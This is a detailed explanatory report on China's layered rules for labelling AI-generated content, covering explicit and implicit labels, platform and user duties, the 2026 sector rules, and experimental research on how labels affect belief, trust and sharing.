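In today's terms, the notice text and the explicit watermark are explicit labels, and the other two are implicit. The guide also recommends a clear text or voice notice when a service switches from a human to an AI and users might not realise it, as on a customer-service line.

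Under the guide, a notice in the chatbot's interface, below the conversation, is enough, and text does not need an implicit watermark. This is practical advice, but it is hard to reconcile with Articles 16 and 17, which require marks on the content itself and make no exception for text. Readers of the copied restaurant review would also not see the notice.

### Twenty pixels or 0.3%

The minimum size for a notice in a picture or video is a text height of 20 pixels or 0.3% of the screen's area. Akin's *Technical Committee Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023) gives these figures for the draft guide, and Inside Privacy gives the same ones for the final version. The text goes in the four corners according to Akin and "preferably in the corners" according to Inside Privacy, which may only be a difference in summarising.

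The word "or" weakens the minimum, because a provider can pick whichever figure is easier to meet. The six characters 人工智能生成 ("AI-generated"), each roughly square, cover 0.3% of a 512 by 512 pixel picture when they are only 11 pixels high. In a 4K video frame (3,840 by 2,160 pixels), they meet the other minimum at 20 pixels high but cover only about 0.03% of the frame. Hardly anyone could read them on a phone, which shrinks the frame to fit its screen.

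The figures for implicit watermarks are more demanding. Inside Privacy lists how much of a work someone should be able to cut away without losing the mark:

- For an image, any part that covers more than half of it and measures at least 384 by 384 pixels should contain the full watermark.
- For a video, any continuous five seconds should contain it.
- For an audio clip, any continuous ten seconds should.

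Cropping the edge off a picture or posting a short excerpt of a video would therefore not remove the mark. But these figures apply to the work as the service generated it. The watermark may not survive if a platform compresses the file or someone films the screen with a phone.

The watermark must include at least the provider's name. The metadata entry begins with the letters AIGC, short for AI-generated content, followed by the service provider, the time and an identification number for the content. Investigators could have used these three items to trace a downloaded picture to a company and then, through its logs, to an account. A format for the hidden mark existed from August 2023, but only as a recommendation.

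### What providers still could not know in 2024

A company that launched an image generator in 2024 had to add a technical mark to every picture, but Article 16 didn't specify whether that meant a watermark, a metadata entry or both, or which details the mark had to contain. The company could follow the guide and use both, but its competitors might not do the same, and a later standard might change the format.

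Following the guide fully would not have let one company read another's watermarks. The guide recommends that each provider have a tool for extracting the watermarks from its own content. It lists broad families of techniques that companies should use but sets no common encoding method. If someone uploaded a picture from Baidu's Wenxin Yige to Douyin, Douyin would need Baidu's tool to find the watermark, and would first have to guess that the picture came from Baidu. To be sure about a picture of unknown origin, it would have to run every provider's tool on it.

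The metadata entry was more promising because any program could search for the letters AIGC. But providers could leave it out, screenshots did not preserve it, and platforms had no duty to check for it.

TechNode reported in September 2024 that Douyin and other large platforms already required creators to label AI-generated content. The CAC had just published the draft of the 2025 Measures, which proposed requiring users nationwide to declare such content.

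Yu Yonghe, head of the CAC's bureau for network management technology, later acknowledged that a formal technical solution came only with the 2025 rules. In an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026), Yu explains that the CAC based implicit labels on metadata because many small and medium-sized websites lacked the skills for watermarking. In February 2026, Yu still listed mutual recognition of implicit labels across platforms among the work to be done.

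## How the 2025 Measures connect the layers

By the end of 2024, a company with an image generator had to read several departmental rules and a voluntary guide to find out how to label its pictures. The 2025 Measures did not replace any of these documents. Four agencies signed the Measures on 7 March 2025, and Inside Privacy reported that the CAC released them a week later. Six of their 14 articles rely on other documents for part of their meaning.

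The CAC presents this as deliberate. A CAC official told reporters that three earlier rules already required labels and that the Measures, "as a normative document", further refine how to carry out those requirements. English readers can miss this because the translation in Geopolitechs omits the words "normative document", and Linklaters' *China* calls the Measures "the first special-purpose legislation" under the three rules. An expert commentary on the news site Huanqiu, *给人工智能生成合成内容贴上数字标识*, is closer to the CAC's description, treating the Measures as a more detailed and more technical version of the 2022 labelling principle.

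### Scope through three earlier rules

Article 2 applies the Measures to online service providers that fall under the Algorithm Provisions, the Deep Synthesis Provisions or the Generative AI Measures. The Chinese text lists the three without a conjunction, but only "or" makes sense, because the Measures require a platform to check uploads even if it generates nothing itself.

Each rule covers a different set of companies. A face-swapping app falls under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, and a chatbot such as Doubao falls under both those provisions and the Generative AI Measures. Douyin recommends videos, so the Algorithm Provisions would cover it even if it had no AI tools of its own.

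The Algorithm Provisions cover search and filtering, so a search box may be enough to bring a small forum into scope, even if it shows posts in chronological order and offers no AI tools. Article 2 doesn't specify how simple a search function can be and still count.

This way of drafting means the Measures don't need their own definition of scope, but any uncertainty in the older definitions also applies to the Measures. If regulators amend one of the three rules, the scope of the Measures will change too.

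### From Articles 16 and 17 to Articles 4 and 5

Article 4 of the 2025 Measures requires an explicit label when a service falls under the first paragraph of Article 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which covers listed services that might confuse or mislead the public. It also specifies where the label goes in each medium. It doesn't define when content is confusing, so companies have no more guidance on that point than they had in 2023.

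This condition applies because Article 4 includes it by reference, although the CAC official mentions it in only one of two relevant answers. The other answer, a summary of what providers must do, leaves it out. Geopolitechs' English version of that summary also adds the word "all", so that providers appear to have to label "all" generated content. SESEC's *China’s Action in Regulating AI-Generated Content*, which describes the draft, explains that regulators included the condition because they wanted to require explicit labels only where the risk of confusion was high.

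However, the condition matters less than it used to because of two other articles. Article 5 implements Article 16 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions by requiring an implicit label in the file's metadata, and Article 6 requires a platform that finds such a label to put a conspicuous notice next to the post. Both apply whether or not the content could mislead anyone. If someone uploads the fantasy series' dragon to Douyin with its metadata intact, viewers should therefore see a notice, even if the company that generated it did not have to label it visibly.

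Article 5 also settles whether the technical mark should be a metadata entry or a watermark, which Article 16 had left open. It requires a metadata entry stating that the content is synthetic and giving the provider's name or code and a number for the item. The Measures encourage digital watermarks but do not require them.

The CAC did not require hidden marks in text or watermarks in multimedia files, explaining that they were still technically difficult or might raise companies' costs. It wanted more safety "at reasonable cost" and pointed to cheaper methods such as a symbol in a text, a rhythm in an audio clip and the metadata entry.

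Metadata is enough to answer the CAC's three questions about what is synthetic, who generated it and where it came from, as long as it stays in the file. The entry identifies the content as synthetic and names the company whose service generated it, but not the user. The platform then adds its own name or code and a second number, which show where the file was published. An unnamed lawyer quoted by Geopolitechs expected the Measures' effectiveness to depend partly on resistance to tampering and on whether different companies' tools work together.

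The CAC's position on text is hard to reconcile with the legal ranks of the documents. Article 16 makes no exception for text, and a normative document cannot cancel a duty in a departmental rule. A chatbot company that puts no hidden mark in its answers is therefore relying more on the CAC's explanation than on the wording of Article 16. This is probably safe, since the CAC is the lead agency for both documents.

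### Duties for platforms and users

The closest predecessor to Article 6 is the hold-back rule in Article 9 of the Algorithm Provisions, though Article 6 doesn't cite any older rule. Article 6 adds the steps a platform is supposed to take to find unmarked synthetic content.

The CAC's word "refine" fits users' duties less well. Article 10 requires people who publish synthetic content on a platform to declare it and use the platform's labelling function. None of the three rules cited in the Measures imposes a similar duty on users. The 2019 Provisions do, but only for audio and video, so the duty was new in 2025 for people posting generated pictures or stories.

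Article 10 also bans people from "maliciously" deleting, altering, forging or concealing labels. Article 18 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which ranks higher, does not require malice. Someone who crops a picture to improve its composition and cuts off the label in the process has probably not breached Article 10 but could still have breached Article 18.

### Standards, filings and penalties

Article 11 also requires providers to comply with mandatory national standards. It doesn't name the Labelling Standard, so a revised edition would apply without any change to the Measures. According to the CAC official, the Measures set out each party's duties and the standard specifies how to carry them out. The standardisation authorities issued the Labelling Standard on 28 February 2025, a week before the agencies signed the Measures. The CAC allowed about six months before both took effect so that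 companies could study the rules and build the functions they needed.

Article 12 requires companies to submit material on how they label content when they go through either of two older procedures, filing an algorithm or carrying out a security assessment. Conventus Law observed in 2024, before the Measures were final, that officials were already paying close attention to labels in these procedures. Officials can ask a company about its labels directly during a filing, instead of searching for unmarked content online.

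In the Chinese text, the same article requires providers to share labelling information to support and assist the people preventing and fighting crime. The English version in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) mistranslates this as a requirement to share information to combat "the provision of support and assistance" for crimes.

Article 13 leaves penalties to higher-ranking documents, so an official who finds a missing label has to trace the duty to one of the older layers. This is fairly easy when a metadata entry is missing, because that duty comes from Article 16, but much harder when a user fails to declare that a picture is AI-generated.

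### Whether the 2019 Provisions still apply

Article 1 lists the legal bases of the Measures as the Cybersecurity Law, the three departmental rules and other "laws, administrative regulations and departmental rules". The 2019 Provisions are not on the list, probably because of their rank. In form they are a normative document, not a law, administrative regulation or departmental rule. Their omission therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the CAC regards them as obsolete.

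The Measures end with a start date and contain no repeal clause. The three departmental rules do not repeal the 2019 Provisions either, so the Provisions are probably still in force, although agencies can also withdraw old documents by a separate announcement.

Newer rules now cover much of the labelling content of the 2019 Provisions. Article 10 of the Measures sets a more precise duty for a person who posts a face-swapped video, and Article 6 gives the platform more precise instructions. But several parts of the 2019 Provisions have no full equivalent in the Measures, such as the security assessment before launch, the ban on synthetic false news and the duty to correct rumours. The duty to deploy detection software also still matters, because Article 6 covers what a platform does once it detects traces of AI but is less direct about having to look for them.

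The Measures don't repeat the rule on holding back unmarked clips either, but they don't conflict with it. A platform that adds its notice as soon as it finds an unmarked clip complies with both, and viewers may not notice an interruption.

### What changed from the September 2024 draft

The CAC published a draft of the Measures on 14 September 2024 and took comments for a month. The draft was structured much like the final text, with explicit and implicit labels, three grades of platform notice and a user declaration. The table lists the main differences, as far as they are clear from CMS's *China proposes new regulations on AI-generated content labelling*, Xinhua's *China proposes new regulation on labeling AI-generated content* (2024), Conventus Law and SESEC.

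| Point | September 2024 draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aims | National security, the public interest and people's rights | The healthy development of AI, the public interest and people's rights |
| AI that a company does not offer to the mainland public | Expressly excluded | No exclusion in the Measures themselves |
| App stores | Check that an app has the required labelling functions | Ask whether an app generates content and, if so, check its labelling material |
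| Uploads with traces of AI but no metadata label or declaration | Platform can treat them as suspected synthetic content | Platform treats them as suspected synthetic content |
| Violations that lead to action under other rules | Those with severe consequences | All |
| Start date | In 2024, day left open | 1 September 2025 |

The change to the rule on violations probably matters most. Under the draft as CMS describes it, a company could have left out labels for months and argued that nothing serious had happened. Article 13 of the final text does not require serious consequences, although the higher-ranking rule that an official relies on may.

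The final text is easier for app stores to comply with, because a store can read a developer's document more quickly than it can test every function of an app. But the document may not match what the app does after its next update.

The list of aims no longer includes national security and now includes the development of AI. This change has limited significance because the Measures are still based on the Cybersecurity Law, though the new wording suits the CAC's emphasis on low costs.

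According to SESEC, European companies asked through their chamber of commerce how to label content that is only partly AI-generated. The request had little effect on the Measures. Article 3 still covers any information "generated or synthesised" with AI and sets no minimum share, so it is unclear how it applies to a photograph in which an AI tool has replaced a grey sky with a blue one.

### One face-swapped video on four dates

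Suppose a fan uses a Chinese app to put a celebrity's face on the lead actor in a film scene, downloads the clip and posts it on a video platform. The clip looks real enough to fool people. The table shows who would have had to do what, depending on when the fan did this. Each row adds to the earlier rules, which stayed in force.

| Date | New rules since the row above | The app | The fan | The platform |
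|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2019 Provisions | Mark the clip conspicuously, in any format | Mark the clip conspicuously, in any format | Run detection software; if it finds the clip unmarked, stop transmitting it until someone has marked it |
| Mid-2022 | Algorithm Provisions | Same as in 2020 | Same as in 2020 | Also mark an unmarked clip itself before transmitting it further |
| Late 2023 | Deep Synthesis Provisions and Generative AI Measures | Put a conspicuous label in a reasonable position, add a technical mark and keep logs | Mark the clip, and leave the app's labels in place | Same as in mid-2022 |
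| Late 2025 | 2025 Measures and Labelling Standard | Put an explicit label in the opening frame and around the playback area, include one in the downloaded file, and add an implicit label to the metadata | Declare the clip as synthetic and use the platform's labelling function | Check the metadata, the fan's declaration and any traces of AI; put a matching notice next to the clip and add its own details to the metadata |

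If everyone obeyed the rules, viewers in 2020 and late 2025 would have seen much the same thing, a video with a notice that it was synthetic. If the fan didn't disclose that the clip was synthetic, the platform in 2020 had to recognise the face-swap from the pictures alone, with immature software, whereas in late 2025 it can read in the metadata that the clip is synthetic and which company's app produced it. If the fan had filmed the screen with a second phone, the new file would lack that metadata, and the platform would again depend on detection, perhaps helped by a visible label that survived in the picture.

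The result also changes if the clip is an obvious joke, with the celebrity's face on a cartoon penguin. From 2023, Article 17 doesn't require the app to add a conspicuous label, because the clip is unlikely to confuse anyone. The 2019 wording has no such exception, so it arguably still requires a label. In late 2025 the fan must declare the clip whether or not it could confuse anyone.

If someone reposts the 2020 video in late 2025, the file will probably have no implicit label, since no rule required one when the app made it. The person who reposts it still has to declare it, because Article 10 applies to publishing synthetic content, not to making it. The Measures have no exception for older material, but they don't clearly require platforms to review what users posted before September 2025.

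### Services outside the Measures

The Generative AI Measures, one of the older layers, still contain the exclusion that was dropped from the draft. Article 2 excludes companies, universities, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. In *平衡与发展* (2023), the law firm Han Kun welcomed the exclusion because it lightened the burden on developers still building a model and reassured companies that wanted AI only for internal work.

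A bank whose employees draft memos with an in-house assistant therefore doesn't have to label the memos. If its marketing department makes a poster with the same assistant and posts it on WeChat, the bank is a platform user and has to declare the poster under Article 10. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a tool sold only to business clients, because the rule doesn't specify whether such clients are "the public". The exclusion applies only under the Generative AI Measures, so an excluded service could still come under the Deep Synthesis Provisions if it counts as an internet information service.

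Norton Rose Fulbright expected the draft to cover providers outside China that target the mainland public, and nothing in the final text suggests otherwise. A foreign image generator that isn't aimed at people in China has no duty to add the metadata the Measures require. People still repost its pictures on Chinese platforms, and they also post clips made with free software on home computers. In both cases there may be no generation provider for the Measures to bind, so whether viewers are warned depends on the user's honesty and the platform's software.

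### The sector rules of 2026

The CAC official also told reporters that special labelling rules for particular activities take precedence over the Measures. This follows from two clauses in the older layers. The Deep Synthesis Provisions give precedence only to other laws and administrative regulations, while the Generative AI Measures give it to any separate state provisions on news publishing, film and television production, or artistic creation. A rule from the broadcasting authority would normally rank too low to qualify under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, but it can qualify under the Generative AI Measures.

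The broadcasting authority's rules for micro-dramas are the most specific example. *《微短剧发展管理办法》9月1日起施行* (白, 2026) reports that they cover serials with episodes of under 20 minutes. Article 34 requires production companies and broadcasters of a micro-drama generated or made with AI to follow the relevant state rules and, in line with them, add a notice in an obvious position in every episode (text in 新京报, *《微短剧发展管理办法》公布 9月1日起施行*, 2026).

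This differs from the 2025 Measures in two ways. It binds the production company, which may be only a customer of an AI service. It also has no condition about confusing the public, so a micro-drama full of generated dragons needs a notice even though no viewer would think they are real. Reading the words "in accordance with" the relevant rules as restoring that condition is arguable but unattractive, because it would exempt most fantasy, an obvious use for AI in dramas.

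Article 34 doesn't set a format for the notice, and its references to other state rules suggest that the general labelling rules still apply. It also doesn't say how much AI a series can use before it counts as AI-made. Enforcement may be easier than for ordinary uploads, because every micro-drama has to pass a review before release, and the reviewer can ask for a missing notice then. The authorities review the two higher categories, and the broadcaster itself reviews low-budget series.

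For other programmes, the only source is the broadcasting authority's statement at its September 2026 press conference that those made with AI must carry a label. According to 李, officials mentioned AI in television series, web series, variety shows and animation, and said people must review the key stages of production and the finished programme. As reported, the officials did not specify the label's format or the rule requiring it, so it is unclear whether they were announcing a new duty or restating existing ones.

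The rules for human-like AI companions go beyond ordinary labelling. Five agencies published them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of talking in order to keep up an emotional relationship with the user. 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) reports that providers must label AI-generated content, as already required, and take effective steps to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, not a person. If a user shows signs of dependence, the provider must give further reminders, for example in a pop-up window.

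These rules therefore supplement the 2025 Measures. A line at the bottom of the chat window may be enough as an explicit label, but a lonely user who has seen it every evening for a year has probably stopped reading it. Chen Zihan argues in a Legal Daily column, *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* (2026), that regulators can label, review or delete a finished piece of content, but a series of messages that are each lawful can still add up to emotional manipulation.

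Customer service, question answering, work assistants and study tools fall outside the companion rules as long as they don't involve a lasting emotional relationship. Zhang Ying, in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”* (2026), doubts this boundary will hold, because people also turn to general chatbots for comfort. If someone talks to a work assistant every night about a divorce, the answers need the same labels as any other generated text. Whether the provider must also show a pop-up depends on whether officials judge the service by its purpose or by how people use it.

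## Explicit labels and their effect on readers

Under the Labelling Standard, the ordinary label on a chatbot's answer can be as small as a superscript "AI" after the last word. Pictures and videos need much larger labels, and a sound recording can carry a short rhythm instead of words.

Article 4 of the CAC's 2025 Measures sets where the label goes in each medium. Clause 5 of the standard specifies its wording, size and duration.

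| Medium | Form of the label | Position | Size and duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Written notice or superscript "AI" | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle | No minimum size |
| Image | Written notice | Edge or corner | Text height at least 5% of the shortest side |
| Audio | Spoken notice or rhythm | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle | Normal speaking speed; clearly recognisable rhythm |
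| Video | Written notice | Edge or corner of the opening frame; optional repeats later | Text height at least 5% of the shortest side; at least two seconds at normal playback speed |
| Virtual scene | Written notice | Edge or corner of the opening frame; optional repeats later | Text height at least 5% of the shortest side |
| Chat or other interface | Written notice | Near the content, or at the top, bottom or background of the screen | No minimum size; stays on screen |

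Every written or spoken notice must name the technology, as "AI" or 人工智能 (artificial intelligence), and include 生成 (generated), 合成 (synthesised) or both. The standard gives AI生成 as an example for text and 人工智能生成合成 for pictures. A notice that reads AI制作 ("made with AI") does not comply, because it contains neither required verb.

### Text and chat windows

Article 4 lets a text service put a notice or a common symbol in the text itself, or a prominent notice on the interface or around the text. A chatbot company can therefore comply by keeping a permanent line at the bottom of the chat window. The 2022 rules had left unclear whether this was enough.

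That line is not enough if the service also lets users download, copy or export content, because the last paragraph of Article 4 requires the provider to make sure the file contains a proper explicit label. Users can ask for an unlabelled copy under separate conditions. If someone taps "copy" under Doubao's restaurant review, the copied text should include the label. Qingyan, a chatbot from the AI developer Zhipu, shows an "AI-generated" notice and adds a disclaimer to copied text, according to Caixin's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025). It is less clear what happens when a user selects the words by hand, since the phone's own software then does the copying.

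The superscript is the weakest label in the standard. When it appears at the end of a 3,000-word article, only people who finish the article will see it, and some of them will mistake it for a footnote. Article 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which ranks above the standard, requires a *conspicuous* label. But an official could hardly punish a company for using a form that a mandatory national standard explicitly allows.

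### Pictures, videos and virtual scenes

The shortest side of a 1920 by 1080 video is 1,080 pixels, so the text must be at least 54 pixels high. Under the voluntary 2023 guide, 20 pixels was enough. At 54 pixels, the eight characters 人工智能生成合成 take up more than a fifth of the frame's width, which gives companies a good reason to prefer the shorter AI生成.

A percentage also works better than a fixed number of pixels when the resolution changes. In a 4K frame the minimum rises to 108 pixels, whereas the old guide allowed 20. On a phone held upright, a landscape video is roughly four centimetres high, so the smallest permitted letters are about two millimetres high, small but readable.

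The new rule allows smaller letters on pictures whose shortest side is under 400 pixels, because 5% of that side is less than the old minimum of 20 pixels. A web banner measuring 3,000 by 300 pixels, for example, needs letters only 15 pixels high. For a picture that isn't rectangular, such as a round sticker, the company measures the rectangle that encloses it.

Clause 5 requires labels in text and on interfaces to have a legible typeface and colour, but its rule for pictures, videos and virtual scenes covers only the typeface. Pale grey letters on a picture of a cloudy sky might therefore satisfy the standard, though they would probably still breach Article 4, which requires a prominent label.

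A video needs one label in the opening frame and another around the playback area. The second helps people who skip the opening, but it is part of the app or website, so it isn't saved with a downloaded file. Someone who watches the downloaded clip elsewhere may see only the opening label. That label lasts two seconds, about 3% of a one-minute clip, and anyone can trim it off.

Virtual scenes follow the same rules as videos, except that the standard sets no minimum duration for the label and Article 4 doesn't require a second label around the scene. The label is therefore required only when a user enters the scene, however long they stay.

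### Spoken notices and Morse code

A spoken notice must be read at normal speed, which the standard puts at about 120 to 160 Chinese characters a minute. At that pace, 人工智能生成 ("AI-generated") takes 2.25 to 3 seconds.

The alternative is a rhythm of short-long, short-short, which spells "AI" in Morse code. It is quick and doesn't depend on the listener's language, but few people know Morse code. The legal definition requires only that users can plainly perceive an explicit label. Users will certainly hear the rhythm, but they won't know it means the content is AI-generated until they learn the signal.

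A notice at the start must come before the generated sound begins, and one at the end must come after it stops. For voice assistants, customer-service lines and navigation, the start and end are those of "one round of interaction", which the standard doesn't define. If a round is a single question and answer, a driver could hear the notice or the rhythm before every turn, but if it is a whole journey, once is enough. Article 4 also lets audio services show the notice on screen instead, and a navigation app has good reason to do so.

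### When content is confusing enough to need a label

These formats apply only where Article 4 requires an explicit label. It does so when a service listed in Article 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions may confuse or mislead the public. Appendix B of the standard lists typical cases. It repeats the Article 17 examples, such as chatbots, cloned voices and swapped faces, and adds generated music and other audio, images generated from text, and video generated from text or pictures.

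The additions weaken the argument that the list excludes pictures without people. An image generator is now a typical case whether it draws faces or landscapes. However, Appendix B is only informative, so it explains the duty without extending it. Its opening line also keeps the condition about confusion, so the company behind the fantasy dragon can still argue that the dragon needs no explicit label.

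Which content needs a label depends on what counts as confusion. The term could cover only false ideas about the facts, or it could also cover mistakes about who or what made the content. On the broader reading, nearly every realistic picture, song or essay would need a label. If music generation is a typical case for labels, the drafters may have intended that reading, because a song makes no claim about events and a listener can usually be mistaken only about its origin.

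The inclusion of music doesn't prove the wider reading, since a song in a cloned voice could make people believe a real singer recorded it. But the wider reading also fits the CAC official's explanation that Article 4 is meant to ensure generated content has a proper explicit label when it reaches the public. A company that wants to avoid trouble should probably assume origin counts.

### A beauty filter, a noise remover and a polished essay

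For faces and voices, Appendix B covers editing services that "significantly change" a person's identifying features. A filter that evens out skin probably needs no explicit label because the person is still recognisable, but one that narrows the jaw and enlarges the eyes until colleagues wouldn't recognise the person probably does. Many apps offer both effects on one slider, and the standard doesn't specify where on the slider the change becomes significant.

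When AI noise removal takes the traffic out of an interview, the words and the voice stay the same, so listeners aren't misled about what the speaker said. But if the software also invents words to replace those that a passing lorry drowned out, listeners will take this generated speech for the speaker's own.

An AI-polished essay is the hardest of the three, because the item on text covers services that simulate a natural person to generate *or edit* text, and it doesn't require a significant change. Read literally, it could cover even light editing. A tool that only corrects commas is probably safe, since it hardly simulates a person and misleads nobody. A tool that turns a student's rough notes into fluent prose does simulate a writer, and it would mislead a teacher who marks the essay for style. Readers of a washing machine manual probably wouldn't care about the same amount of polishing.

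If the essay needs a label, the required wording overstates what the AI did. "Polished by AI" isn't allowed because it doesn't include "generated" or "synthesised". AI辅助生成 ("generated with AI assistance") meets the requirement, but it still suggests that a machine wrote the essay. Readers tend to take such labels literally. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people distrusted headlines marked as AI-generated, even true ones, because they assumed that AI had made up the whole story.

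Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, replaced its "Made with AI" label with "AI Info" after users complained that the original label had wrongly flagged their images (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025, *That's another doom I haven't thought about*). A Chinese provider that has to label an image can't use such vague wording. Its only other option is to decide that the edit is too slight to need an explicit label, and it must still add the implicit one.

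### Whether people notice labels

In the laboratory, people notice explicit labels. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people as they looked at real and generated faces labelled "Made with AI", labelled "Made by a human" or left unlabelled. Labelled faces produced a stronger early brain response of a kind linked to detecting mismatches, and people's eyes stopped more often and for less time. Brain responses to real and generated faces showed no clear difference, which left the label as the main clue to a face's origin.

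The Chinese picture label is similar, with a few words on or beside the image. But these participants looked at one face at a time in a laboratory, and people scrolling through Douyin are much less attentive. Höltervennhoff and colleagues held discussions with 18 people from the EU and the United States, and many had never noticed the AI labels on platforms that already used them.

A label that stays on screen for a long time is hard to miss. Fu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *From AI labels to trust*, used a video of five minutes and 24 seconds with a label in the upper-left corner throughout. The researchers excluded only eight of the 640 people who completed the experiment for failing to identify which version they had watched. This result is weak evidence about labels that disappear after two seconds, which none of the experiments described here tested.

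Some blind users also miss written labels completely. *Signals of Provenance* (2025), a study with sighted and blind users, found that sighted participants liked a single-line AI label for its simplicity, while blind participants often missed it because of how the page was built for their screen readers. The Chinese standard requires text in the picture or video itself, and screen readers generally can't read words that exist only as pixels. Clause 5 does not require a spoken alternative for pictures or video.

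### Effects on belief

Evidence from Chinese participants is thin. Fu and colleagues analysed responses from 617 people aged 18 to 25, recruited through Credamo, a Chinese survey platform, so most were probably Chinese. Everyone watched the same AI-generated lesson on a time-management method, in high or low picture quality, with or without the label "AI-Generated Content/Synthetic Video". The label lowered the video's perceived authenticity by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale. Its effect on trust was smaller and not statistically significant.

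This label resembles the Chinese one in its wording and corner position. The paper gives its text height as 16 pixels, well under the 54 that China's rules require for full-HD video, but reports that the label covered about 5% of the frame. Both figures can be right only if people watched in a small player, where 16 pixels would come close to the Chinese minimum. The video was a harmless lesson on time management, and a viewer who learns that AI made such a lesson has little reason to doubt the advice.

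Xiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Content Disclosure and Prolonged Short-Video Engagement*, used an AI-generated weather report, a subject where accuracy matters more. Only 17% of the 81 people in a preliminary test recognised the clip as AI-generated. In the main experiment, 720 short-video users aged 18 to 24 watched the clip with or without an AI label. The label lowered trust in the content by about half a point on a seven-point scale among people who knew little about AI, and by 1.1 points among those who knew a lot. The researchers are at Chinese universities, but they recruited through TikTok-related online spaces and did not record where participants lived. Because they tested only one clip, it is also hard to tell how much of the effect is due to the label and how much to this particular weather report.

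In an earlier Chinese experiment, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy*, Li and Yang of Beijing Normal University tested labels on accurate and inaccurate texts. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues' summary, the labels had no significant effect on perceived accuracy, credibility or willingness to share. By contrast, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that labels lowered the perceived accuracy of text in a representative sample of British adults, but had limited effects beyond that. The British paper suggests that results for text may differ partly because most studies rely on volunteers from online panels.

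In larger Western experiments, labels on misleading pictures also lowered belief a little. Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans in total, each of whom saw a post with an AI-generated picture that journalists or fact-checkers had flagged as misleading. In the first experiment, an "AI-Generated" label reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations. The average person who saw the label believed the claim about as much as someone at the 44th percentile of belief among those who didn't. A "Manipulated" label reduced belief by 0.27 standard deviations, nearly twice as much. The Chinese wording is much closer to "AI-Generated", since it describes how the content was made and does not warn that it may deceive.

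All of Wittenberg and colleagues' pictures were misleading, so any loss of belief was an improvement. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also tested how labels affect belief in true claims. They showed 1,354 people from the EU and the United States 24 posts each, divided equally between true and false claims and between AI-generated and human-made pictures. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels, and one saw some pictures labelled incorrectly. The label was "AI-Generated", in black on white, in the top-right corner of the picture. Of the labels in these experiments, it is probably the closest to the Chinese picture label.

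People correctly judged false claims with AI-generated pictures 84.9% of the time when the pictures had labels and 82.1% of the time when they didn't. But people in the groups with labels were also less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI-generated pictures. They seem to have treated the label as a sign that the claim was false, when it means only that the picture was made with AI.

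Overall, labels made people very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Their score fell from 0.47 to 0.41, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. The result depends on the mix of posts. Half of the AI-generated pictures in the experiment accompanied true claims, and the researchers had to write captions for these because they couldn't find enough real examples. The label would help readers more in a feed where most realistic AI pictures accompany false claims. In China, companies have reasons to label almost everything, so many labels will appear on honest content.

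### Effects on persuasion and sharing

People can doubt where a message came from and still accept its argument. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and named no author to the rest. The messages moved support for the policy by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed that effect by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of just under two points.

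So the label could have removed at most about a fifth of the message's effect, and probably removed none. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% accepted that an AI had written the text, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. The result doesn't apply directly to China, because the label described the AI as an "expert" trained in US policy, which may have made the message more credible. A bare AI生成 at the end of a text includes no such description. The messages were also factual and on subjects that few people feel strongly about, and the researchers had corrected the errors in them by hand.

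Labels also appear to do little to stop people sharing content. Wittenberg and colleagues found that a plain "AI-Generated" label lowered people's belief in a post but had no significant effect on their stated willingness to share, like or comment on it. Fu and colleagues found no significant effect on willingness to share the lesson. These results are discouraging if Chinese regulators hope that labels will slow the spread of rumours, though both studies measured what people said they would do, not what they did.

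Xiao and colleagues found that the label they tested made people more willing to keep watching short videos, which they attribute to curiosity and novelty. The label also reduced trust and increased the sense of risk, which made people less willing to keep watching, but in the researchers' model these effects offset only about 60% of the gain. The relative size of the effects is uncertain because participants answered all the questions at the same time, after one clip.

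### Content without a label

Labels may also change how people see unlabelled content. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, people in the groups with labels were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made photographs. They may have assumed that the platform had checked every post and found no problem with the unlabelled ones. This could make people more likely to believe an old photograph of a flood with a new date in the caption, which AI labelling rules would not cover because the photograph is not AI-generated.

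Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan looked for the same side effect with Instagram-style posts in Germany in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*. Seeing labelled pictures made unlabelled ones seem slightly more authentic. This increase was about a fifth the size of the drop in perceived authenticity that labels caused for the pictures carrying them. An earlier experiment by Altay and Gilardi did not find this side effect with news headlines, so it may be limited to pictures or too small to detect reliably.

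The side effect could be more serious in China than these averages suggest. It is only a fifth of a modest effect for any one picture, but people see far more unlabelled posts than labelled ones. Viewers in China also have more reason to trust an unlabelled post, since they may know that the law requires companies to label AI-generated content. They would then be more likely to believe a fake that someone made at home with free software and posted without declaring it.

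*The paradox of AI content labeling* reports two online experiments with 760 people, which used imitation Bilibili and TikTok pages to compare clear labels, ambiguous labels and no labels. Ambiguous labels made people significantly more likely to avoid the content, while clear ones did not. This supports the Chinese standard's requirement that generation providers use fixed wording. It also suggests that people may avoid posts carrying the notices that platforms add when they only suspect a post is synthetic.

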